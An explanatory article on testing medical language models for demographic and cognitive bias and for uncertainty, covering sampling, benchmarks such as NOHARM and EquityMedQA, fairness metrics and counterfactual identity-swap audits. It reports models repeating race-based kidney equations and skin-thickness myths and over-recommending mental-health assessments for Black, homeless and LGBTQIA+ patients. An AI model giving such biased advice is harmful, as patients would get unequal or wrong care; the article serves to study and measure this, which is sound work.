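# Bias detection and uncertainty quantification for large language models in medicine

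## How medical language models produce answers, and what bias and uncertainty mean

Bias detection and uncertainty quantification are two ways of testing the medical advice that large language models give. A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Bias detection checks whether answers change with details that should not matter, such as a patient's race or a stray remark in the notes. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. Medicine needs both because a wrong answer about chest pain can read as fluently as a correct one.

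### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far (the question, any standing instructions from the company that runs it, and what it has already written), computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

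One setting, the temperature T, controls how the scores become probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing a level of urgency from three tokens: "emergency" with a score of 2, "urgent" with 1 and "routine" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "emergency" rises to 87%. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 51%, and the probability of "routine" rises to 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the top token every time.

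So at any temperature well above zero, the same question can get different answers on different tries. Testers use this variation to estimate the probabilities of the answers without access to them, a method called repeated sampling. If a tester asks the model the urgency question 100 times at a temperature of 1, it will answer "emergency" about 67 times.

The 67% is the probability that the model writes "emergency" after this particular text. The share of such patients who actually have an emergency may be different. A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match the observed share of correct answers. A model can also divide its probability between wordings that mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so each wording gets a lower probability than the diagnosis as a whole.

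Many testers never see the probabilities. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, can read the probability of every token. A hosted commercial model runs on the company's servers, and the company decides which probabilities, if any, to return with the text. It has a reason to withhold them, because they make it easier for a competitor to train a copy of the model. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. Any probability available for the final answer then depends on text that the user cannot read.

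### What people use them for

The largest medical use of language models is probably ordinary people asking chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is triage (sorting patients by urgency) done at home. Use is higher among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income adults (28%), and among Asian adults (56%, English speakers only) than white adults (29%). Only 5% of users call the information not too helpful or not at all helpful, but this measures satisfaction, and a patient may have no way to spot a bad answer. People without regular access to care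 are the least likely to have a doctor who would catch a mistake, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that they trust AI slightly more.

More than 80% of physicians now use AI in their practice, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Many of them use OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers questions about drugs, tests and treatments from the medical literature. The company says about 40% of physicians use it. Hospitals also use language models to summarise long patient records, to draft radiology reports and discharge letters for a clinician to correct, and to help with triage.

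How good are the answers? It depends heavily on how one asks, and the traditional way of asking is an exam.

### What an exam leaves out

Studies throughout this field use two collections of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. MedQA's roughly 12,700 English questions come from material in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Most describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian postgraduate medical entrance exams, many of which are short factual questions. Both collections are popular mostly because they are multiple choice, so a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and a test of bias or confidence can start from an agreed correct answer.

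These tests no longer separate good models from very good ones. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) calls them "increasingly saturated". The study instead used five deliberately difficult cases, for which clinicians wrote 184 marking criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 met 47% of the criteria on average, GPT 5.4 met 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 37%. The models met 80% to 90% of the criteria with the lowest weight but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Five cases are very few, and none of the three models is still its maker's newest, but that gap is too wide to dismiss.

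*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that an open question makes the model generate an answer without seeing any candidates, which is part of what makes it difficult. Open answers are also harder to mark, since a correct answer can take many forms and can appear alongside an incorrect one. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), which used questions about hospital discharge summaries, all 23 models scored lower on open-ended answers than on multiple choice when the questions concerned clinical content. But the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95, so multiple choice ranked the models about right even while overstating how well they answer open questions.

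A medical exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one right answer. In practice, a patient may leave out an important symptom, and the doctor has to decide what to ask, which of several reasonable tests to order first, and what to tell the patient to watch for at home. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) likens judging clinical readiness by exam scores to judging a driver by the written test alone.

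### Measuring harm: NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), Wu and colleagues tried to measure how well models handle practical clinical work. They built 100 cases across ten specialties from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. They changed details to keep the patients anonymous. Each case also has ten variants that change details specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, for 1,100 tasks in total.

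The marking scheme is unusual. The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the 100 cases, including inappropriate ones. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means that a doctor should not recommend it, so doing so is a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action an extreme rating.

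In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called a cautious second attempt reasonable and planned the next infusion with protective drugs.

Across 20 general models and four specialised clinical tools, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, though every model scored better than doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These percentages come from a marking scheme applied to selected cases and are not rates of injury in real patients. The automatic marker also often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Omissions still matter because readers can notice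 a strange recommendation but have little chance of noticing that one is missing.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians. Those who used GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those who used conventional resources, but they often left out the model's good suggestions. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own.

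Other results point to real but less frequent failures on patients' questions. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues found unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 such questions. They tested models as old as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

### General models against specialised tools

In 2026, a heated dispute arose over whether hospitals should prefer general or specialised models. Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone reported in *Nature Medicine* in June that three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 questions from MedQA and from HealthBench, an OpenAI set of health conversations with marking criteria, and had a panel of AI models assess the answers. In the journal's *Peer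 Review File*, a reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design. Spichak reports that reviewers also objected that the general models' training data may have included the benchmark answers. The team then added 100 real questions from clinicians and had physicians rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

Days later, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written each one. Doctors had typed most of the questions into OpenEvidence. Each system's score was its wins minus its losses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8) and Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5 points (p = 0.70).

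A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a study's data. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true value. A narrow interval means that the study estimated the value precisely, and a wide one means that it had too few cases to do so.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. A small p-value, conventionally below 0.05, counts as evidence of a difference, but a large one, such as 0.70, does not prove there is no difference.

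Neither number measures whether a study's design favors one side. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. On the HealthBench questions, which did not come from its platform, its lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points. The real questions in the NYU study came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, and each side did best on questions from its own kind of user.

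In NOHARM, a third evaluation, the specialised tools did better than the general models. Part of the gap came from prompting, because only the general models needed explicit instructions to be complete before they reached their best scores. On balance, the evidence favours the specialised tools for clinicians' questions, though the margin depends on who wrote the questions and the prompt. Nobody has shown that either kind improves patients' health.

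### Two kinds of bias

An average score can hide which patients get bad answers. Demographic bias is a difference in a model's output that is tied to a patient's group and that the clinical facts do not justify. Some differences are justified. Pregnancy rules out some drugs, and age raises the risk of a heart attack, so a model that ignored either would be dangerous. But recommending weaker pain relief for the same broken leg because the patient is Black would be biased. Many other cases are disputed, and judging them requires explicit fairness criteria.

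Models can learn bias from their training text, which includes records of unequal care and outdated medical beliefs, and from the human ratings used in later training.

Cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that psychologists first described in people. The standard example is anchoring, in which a conclusion stays too close to an early piece of information despite later evidence. A model's output shows the same pattern if a note opens with "patient's husband thinks it is just stress" and the model then plays down an abnormal heart tracing. Here the term describes the pattern in the output and does not imply that the model has a mind. The bias can occur without involving any demographic group, so a test that only swaps race or sex would miss it.

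### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's answer can be uncertain because of missing knowledge. For example, the training text may have barely mentioned a rare drug interaction, or a guideline may have changed after training ended. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and a better model, or one that can look up the guideline, would have less of it.

The case itself may also leave several answers open, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Chest pain with no examination and no heart tracing fits many conditions, and even an expert cardiologist could not choose between them from a two-line message. A better model does not remove this uncertainty, although more information about the patient may. Sometimes the answer stays unclear even with full information. The NOHARM scale reserves its middle ratings, 4 to 6, for actions that specialists still find equivocal after seeing the whole case.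 In the study by Feng and colleagues, two physicians who judged the same pair of answers came within one step of each other on a five-point scale only about three quarters of the time.

The distinction matters because missing knowledge calls for a search or a specialist, while an ambiguous case calls for another question or a test. The reader cannot tell from a single low confidence score which one applies.

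### One patient, two failures

Bias and uncertainty are separate properties, as an invented case shows. A 52-year-old smoker tells a chatbot about two hours of chest pressure, with nausea and sweating, and asks whether to go to the emergency department now or see a doctor later in the week. The right answer is emergency care, whether the patient is a man or a woman. A tester sends the message 20 times with the patient as a man, and all 20 answers say to go now. With the patient as a woman, 19 of the 20 answers suggest anxiety or reflux and an appointment later in the week. Asked how sure it is, the model writes "95%" in both versions. The woman could die if she followed those 19 answers, but they look consistent and confident on their own, and the tester sees the error only by comparing the two versions.

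In another case, the same patient has had a dull ache on and off for three days, once on the stairs and once after a meal, and pressing on the ribs hurts a little. The model answers "go now" 11 times out of 20 for the man and 10 times out of 20 for the woman, and "see a doctor tomorrow" the rest of the time. That difference is well within chance, so there is no sign of bias. But the model is almost equally likely to give either patient either answer, and a chatbot that sent only one answer would not show this. The useful reply here is to ask what brings the pain on, or to recommend a heart tracing that same day.

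## Deciding which differences count as bias and choosing the test cases

In the invented chest-pain case, the smoker needed emergency care whether male or female, so any difference between the two sets of answers was a fault. Most cases are harder. Before calling a difference bias, an auditor has to decide whether the patient's trait should affect the answer to that question.

### When a trait should matter

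Sometimes it must, as with pregnancy and the choice of drugs. Likewise, only someone with a prostate can get prostate cancer. (Even here the organ matters more than the label, since a trans woman usually has a prostate.)

Pain relief for a broken leg is the opposite case, since race has no bearing on the right dose. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) points out that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain in every setting, so human practice is a poor guide. Models can show a similar pattern. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

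When a disease is more common in one group, whether a difference in diagnosis counts as bias can depend on what else is known about the patient. About 16% of Black adults in the US have chronic kidney disease, compared with 13% of white adults, according to the figures in *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. If a patient has vague symptoms and no test results, a model that ranks kidney disease slightly higher for a Black patient is not obviously wrong. Once the blood and urine tests are back, race should have little effect on the diagnosis.

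Before testing any models, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, decided which differences would count as bias by sorting 38 prompts according to whether the patient's identity should affect care. For example, being a lesbian should not change whether a woman needs a Pap smear, but being bisexual may change what a doctor offers a man after condomless sex, because the evidence for one preventive antibiotic comes from gay and bisexual men and trans women. They tested four models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Reviewers judged 43% to 62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47% to 65% when it did not. They saw more severe bias in the answers to prompts that mentioned an identity, although those totals alone suggest no bias.

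### The kidney equation

Doctors have judged badly which differences count as bias. Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and report the result as an eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate). A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. For years the standard equations raised the result for Black patients, by 21.2% in MDRD and 15.9% in its successor, CKD-EPI, according to the *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

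Suppose the calculation gives 18 before the race adjustment. For a Black patient, the successor equation multiplies this by 1.159, giving 20.9. In the US, a patient who is not on dialysis starts to gain waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so a white patient would qualify but a Black patient with the same blood result would not.

*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that in 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory switch immediately to a kidney function equation fitted without race. The US transplant network then let Black candidates claim the waiting time they had lost under the older equations (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*). HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had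 waiting time restored between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years.

Language models learned from decades of text that predates the change. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. Every model repeated debunked racial claims, including nonexistent differences in skin thickness. The lung-capacity answers used race only if the question mentioned it, but the kidney answers could use it either way. An auditor who swapped "Black" for "white" in the kidney question might therefore get the same race-based equation twice and conclude that nothing was wrong. All four models are long out of date, but swapping race in a question can still miss this kind of error.

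Some researchers still defend the old race adjustment. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* notes that including race made the original equations more accurate. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that those equations gave Black and non-Black patients the same recommendations at the same directly measured kidney function. He adds that the new equation would remove the chronic kidney disease diagnosis from a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults. An auditor can reasonably mark race-adjusted answers as errors, because current US guidance rejects them and the lost waiting time harmed patients. But Williams has a point, because treating equal blood results equally is a different goal from being equally accurate for each group.

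### Three standards that can disagree

The simplest standard is the same answer for matched patients. If x stands for the clinical facts and f(x, a) for the model's answer when the patient belongs to group a, the standard requires

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every case x

Auditors test for bias by changing a patient trait and measuring the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes. This test suits cases such as a broken leg, where the trait should not affect the answer.

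A second standard is equal error rates. In triage the dangerous error is a missed emergency, so the standard requires

P(model says "wait" | emergency, group a) = P(model says "wait" | emergency, group b)

The third applies when a model writes patient cases, for example to teach students. The mix of patients should match the real one:

P(group a | disease d) in the model's cases = P(group a | disease d) in reality

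GPT-4 overstated how common prostate cancer and several other diseases are among Black patients, according to earlier work that *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* cites.

A small invented example shows how the standards can conflict. Take 200 emergencies, 100 in each of two groups. In group A, 90 patients report chest pressure, 5 report breathlessness and 5 report only tiredness. In group B the numbers are 60, 30 and 10. Three models follow three different rules:

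| The model sends a patient to emergency care for | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Same answer for matched patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pressure | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Chest pressure, or breathlessness in group B only | 10 | 10 | No |
| Chest pressure or breathlessness | 5 | 10 | Yes |

The first model gives the same answer whenever only the patient's group is changed, but it still misses four times as many emergencies in group B. The second equalises the misses by telling breathless patients in group A to wait. The third is better for both groups, though a gap remains and it would also send more people with harmless breathlessness to emergency care. If asked to write 200 teaching cases of this emergency, any of the three could put 160 of them in group A, although real cases are split evenly between the groups.

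For most clinical advice, identity swaps are a sensible starting point, but an auditor should also compare error rates, because no swap would reveal the first model's bias.

### Why a small gap can mislead

Auditors often summarise unequal performance as a gap, the best group's score minus the worst group's:

ΔM = max M(group) − min M(group)

A small gap in scores between groups doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that is equally bad for everyone has a gap of zero. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *FairLLaVA* with models that write chest X-ray reports. FairLLaVA is their method for training such a model so that age, sex and race are harder to read from its internal values. One of their measures, GREEN, uses a language model to score a report by its clinically significant errors. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.1 overall with a gap of 1.9 points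 between racial groups, while FairLLaVA scored 34.3 with a gap of 10.0. Qwen2.5-7B would therefore count as fairer if judged by the gap alone, even though its reports were much worse.

Their remedy is an equity-scaled score, which divides overall performance by the gap plus one:

ES-M = M(all) / (1 + ΔM)

Equity scaling works on some measures. On RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings and their locations in a generated report with those in the radiologist's report, Qwen again had the smaller racial gap, but FairLLaVA had the higher equity-scaled score, 6.34 to 2.78. Scaling failed on GREEN, where Qwen scored 5.59 and FairLLaVA 3.11. Bhosale and colleagues call such results an artifact of weak overall performance.

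The formula is partly responsible, because the "1" in it stays the same whether scores are written as percentages or fractions. If the same GREEN scores are written as fractions instead of percentages, Qwen gets 0.161 / 1.019 = 0.16 and FairLLaVA gets 0.343 / 1.100 = 0.31, so the order reverses. Because the ranking depends on the choice of scale, it cannot establish which model is fairer.

The scores are also noisy because a gap depends on the two most extreme groups, which are often small. One of the team's analyses had 51 test cases from Hispanic or Latino patients and 1,381 from white patients. Publishing every group's score with its confidence interval is safer and lets readers see both the level and the gap.

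### Where the test cases come from

Exam questions are cheap and easy to mark, but race or sex usually appears in them only as a clue to the diagnosis, if at all. They are also tidier than real consultations, so an unjustified assumption is less likely to affect the model's answer.

Clinicians can write cases that target a known problem. Chang and colleagues interviewed specialists in fields from urogynecology to psychiatry, and medical trainees then wrote the prompts with experts in LGBTQIA+ health. The writers could place the patient's identity where a real note would mention it, often after the first line. This process produced only 38 prompts, too few to measure a small difference. Software can turn one vignette into dozens of versions, as the large vignette audits do, but every version has the same omissions as the original.

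A language model can write thousands of test cases cheaply, but its own stereotypes and gaps in knowledge affect which patients it includes and how it describes them.

Real records contain detail that invented cases lack, but privacy rules limit access and many records have missing or unreliable demographic data. A record also shows what the doctor did, which may not be what the doctor should have done. If doctors undertreated Black patients' pain, a model that copies their decisions will score well when judged against their records. No real patient has an exact double of another race. Bhosale and colleagues approximated one by pairing each X-ray with the most similar image from another group that had the same labelled findings. Across racial groups, the gap between matched pairs on RadGraph-F1 was 6.7 points for FairLLaVA and 13.7 for the comparison model, LLaVA-Rad. On GREEN, the gaps were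 nearly the same, at 23.1 and 24.5. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences between patients whose images look alike.

One way to test for bias is to keep a patient's description the same and change only the race. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* found significant disparities in diagnosis in 21 of 200 reports by GPT-3.5. The model also invented a safari trip to South Africa for Black men.

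People write adversarial questions to provoke failures. Testing with them reveals problems quickly, but a model's failure rate on them is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

### EquityMedQA and its raters

The largest effort of this kind in medicine is probably EquityMedQA, which Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, built at Google to test the company's medical model Med-PaLM 2. It has 4,619 items in seven sets:

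- 182 openly hostile or confused queries, many with a biased premise
- 300 well-meaning questions about US health disparities
- 150 questions that people wrote after studying the model's earlier failures
- 3,558 questions that Med-PaLM 2 wrote from the same failures
- 106 questions on tropical diseases
- 123 human-written and 200 model-written pairs that differ in a trait or other context, such as location

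About four fifths of the collection is model-written. To make the largest set, the team took 121 questions whose answers at least one of three physicians had called biased, asked Med-PaLM 2 for 120 variants of each, and filtered out duplicates and poor ones. Raters generally reported less bias in answers to model-written questions than to human-written ones, so the model-written questions were less effective at exposing bias.

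In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), raters looked for six kinds of bias: inaccuracy for some groups, leaving groups out, stereotypes, ignoring social causes of ill health, accepting a biased premise, and withholding information or opportunities. For the paired questions, they first had to say whether the ideal answers should differ at all. This is also the first decision an auditor has to make, and the raters had difficulty agreeing on it. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the preprint's appendix reports 0.28 for physicians and −0.07 for health equity experts.

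Health equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of answers to the adversarial EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary consumer health questions. But the rate depended heavily on who was rating. On a mixed set of 240 ordinary and adversarial questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings, equity experts in 22% and members of the public in 43%. Counting an answer as biased only if most of its raters agreed cut those figures to 1.7%, 8% and 21%. Among the public, raters aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and those over 65 in 22%. Black raters reported it more often than white raters.

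Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations, equity experts for social ones, and the public for what matches their own experience. Members of the public may also have flagged answers out of caution when they lacked the expertise to judge. These data cannot show which group was right.

The experts missed some factual errors. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth about skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also passed answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney equations. One of those answers gave an equation it called CKD-EPI, with a multiplier of 1.210 for Black patients, which is close to the older MDRD adjustment. The median rating took little more than a minute, which may explain some of these misses. For known falsehoods, a checklist of specific claims is likely to work better than asking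 raters whether an answer seems biased.

### What "22 of 24 studies" can show

*Evaluating and Addressing Demographic Disparities in Medical Large Language Models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 2024, of which 22 had found bias. The count was 15 of 16 studies for gender and 10 of 11 for race or ethnicity.

Researchers who find no bias are less likely to publish, a problem that Omar and colleagues acknowledge, so this count cannot show that 92% of medical language models are biased. If half of all studies found bias, and journals published 90% of those and 10% of the rest, then 90% of the published studies would report bias.

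The studies also measured very different things, including diagnoses, recommendation letters, advice to students and the adjectives that Spanish models attach to women. Many used BERT, a much older kind of model. Only 8 of the 24 met every quality criterion that applied to them.

Whether a study finds bias can depend on what it measures. The review describes a study by Hanna and colleagues as showing no significant racial difference in the tone of ChatGPT's text, while the EquityMedQA preprint cites Hanna and colleagues for significant racial differences in word frequency. Both can be true, but a study that checks enough measures will usually find a significant difference in at least one of them by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

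Later reviews have not removed these problems. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 studies, four of which reported no significant bias. It found a moderate risk of selective reporting in several, and none of the 38 directly assessed bias that arises once a model is in use. *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Rao and colleagues, 2026), whose search ran to June 2025 and included preprints, found that researchers had looked for bias in 278 evaluations of medical language models and had not in 757. In September 2026, members of the same group published *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, a protocol for a fuller review.

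The count of 22 shows that researchers who look for demographic bias in these models can usually find some. Only individual experiments on current models can show how large that bias is and whether it would change a patient's care.

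## Changing the patient's identity and comparing the answers

Researchers call an identity swap a counterfactual test. It is the standard way to look for demographic bias, but the result can depend heavily on details of the setup.

### How to run the test

1. Write a neutral case that gives the symptoms, examination findings and vital signs and calls the person "the patient". Age usually stays in, since it matters medically.
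2. Make copies that each add one attribute, such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income".
3. Have a clinician check that every copy still describes the same medical problem. "Homeless" carries clinical information if the question is whether someone can recover from surgery at home.
4. Use the same model version, prompt and temperature for every copy. If the temperature is above zero, ask each question several times.
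5. Make the model choose from a fixed list of answers, so that a computer can compare them.
6. Compare the answer for each copy with the answer for the neutral version of the same case.

Let yᵢ(0) be the answer to the neutral version of case i, yᵢ(a) the answer after adding attribute a, and n the number of cases. Then

flip rate = (number of cases where yᵢ(a) ≠ yᵢ(0)) / n

average shift = Σᵢ [yᵢ(a) − yᵢ(0)] / n

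The average shift only makes sense if the answers have an order, such as levels of urgency or "no" and "yes" coded as 0 and 1.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure closely. The team used 352 detailed records of children in an emergency department and asked ten open models for a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each copy of a record added one line of "additional patient context" on one of 18 topics, including race, language, insurance and housing. The software always took the model's top answer to keep out random variation. One model still gave the same level in all five trial runs for only 3.7% of the children, and the team dropped it.

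The housing results show why an auditor needs both measures. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model from Alibaba, changed its answer for 18.8% of children when the added line described stable housing and for 18.2% when it described homelessness. These flip rates are almost equal, but most of the changes went in opposite directions. With stable housing, 18.2% of cases moved towards less urgent care and 0.6% towards more urgent care. With homelessness, 2.6% moved towards less urgent care and 15.6% towards more urgent care. If each change counts as one level, the average shifts are about +0.18 and −0.13, where a positive shift is towards less urgent care.

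A model that assigned every child triage level 3 would have a flip rate of zero but be useless. Aljohani and colleagues therefore also added findings that should change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure, Qwen2.5-7B moved 86% of cases to a more urgent level, and a version the team had trained further on triage moved all of them. Few other audits include such a check.

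### Mental-health referrals

The best-known test of this kind is a study that a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, and the versions covered 31 identities plus a control that stated none, as TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* explains. The models answered four questions about each patient:

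- How urgent is the case?
- What further tests does the patient need?
- What treatment does the patient need?
- Does the patient need a mental-health assessment?

The team compared the models' answers with those for the control and with a physician baseline. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental-health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. These differences remained after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

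The most striking results were for mental-health assessments, which the models recommended for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as physicians judged clinically warranted. That ratio therefore combines the effect of the label with any general tendency of the models to recommend too many assessments. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended an assessment in 74% of cases when the text said only that the patient was homeless. Adding the patient's race made little difference, with rates of 77% for homeless white patients and 80% for homeless Black patients.

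An earlier and smaller version of the study gives a fuller breakdown. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 cases, all written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 23 identities and a control. Nine models, including GPT-4o, gave 432,000 answers. For each model and question, the team calculated how far each group's average answer was from the control's, ignoring the direction, and then averaged across groups:

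| Question | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Further tests | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B) |
| Treatment | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Mental-health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

Because the measure ignores direction, random variation can only raise it. The team ran each question once at the models' default settings, so a score of 1% or 2% is weak evidence of bias, though a score of 25% is much harder to attribute to chance. The pooled analysis of all nine models shows the same contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, being Black, Native American, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018, while the significant increases for mental-health assessment ranged from 0.025 to 0.322.

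In the 2024 data, the models' urgency ratings differed by race, but only slightly. The large differences were in whether the models recommended a psychological assessment for someone with, say, a sore back. The common summary that these models "triage patients differently by race" is true of these data but leaves out the large differences. Those still do harm, because an unneeded referral can insult the patient, and a doctor who suspects a psychological cause may stop looking for a physical one.

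Omar and colleagues also took 40 cases in which GPT-4o had recommended an assessment only after they added a patient identity, and challenged the model about its answer. In 30 cases its explanation openly relied on that identity, and it withdrew 20 of those recommendations. It withdrew 4 of the other 10. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o cases in the 2025 study, the same proportion as 20 out of 30. The withdrawals are weak evidence that the model can correct itself, because chatbots often change their answers when challenged, whether or not they were wrong.

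Newer models have not always done better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 the same four questions about 500 cases with 32 labels and a control. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Since GPT-5 recommended screening for everyone in these groups, whatever their symptoms, it must have been responding to the label.

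Two studies of narrower complaints gave opposite results. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write 100 cases of bowel and stomach trouble, and two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them. Ten models then answered four questions about 34 versions of each case, giving 136,000 answers in total. The questions were whether the bowel disease was functional (without visible damage), whether the patient needed more tests, whether they needed an endoscopy and whether to refer them for mental-health care.

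The clearest differences were again in mental-health referral. The study reports them as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the control. The odds of a referral are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. The odds ratio was 1.63 for Black homeless patients (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.99), 1.50 for Black transgender women and 1.49 for low-income patients. If the models referred 30% of control patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they referred 41% of Black homeless patients.

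*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same design with 100 emergency cases of dizziness. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about 34 versions of each case, ten times each, for a total of 2.04 million answers. This time the labels lowered the rate of mental-health referral, by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 14.0), 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points for homeless patients whose race was not stated.

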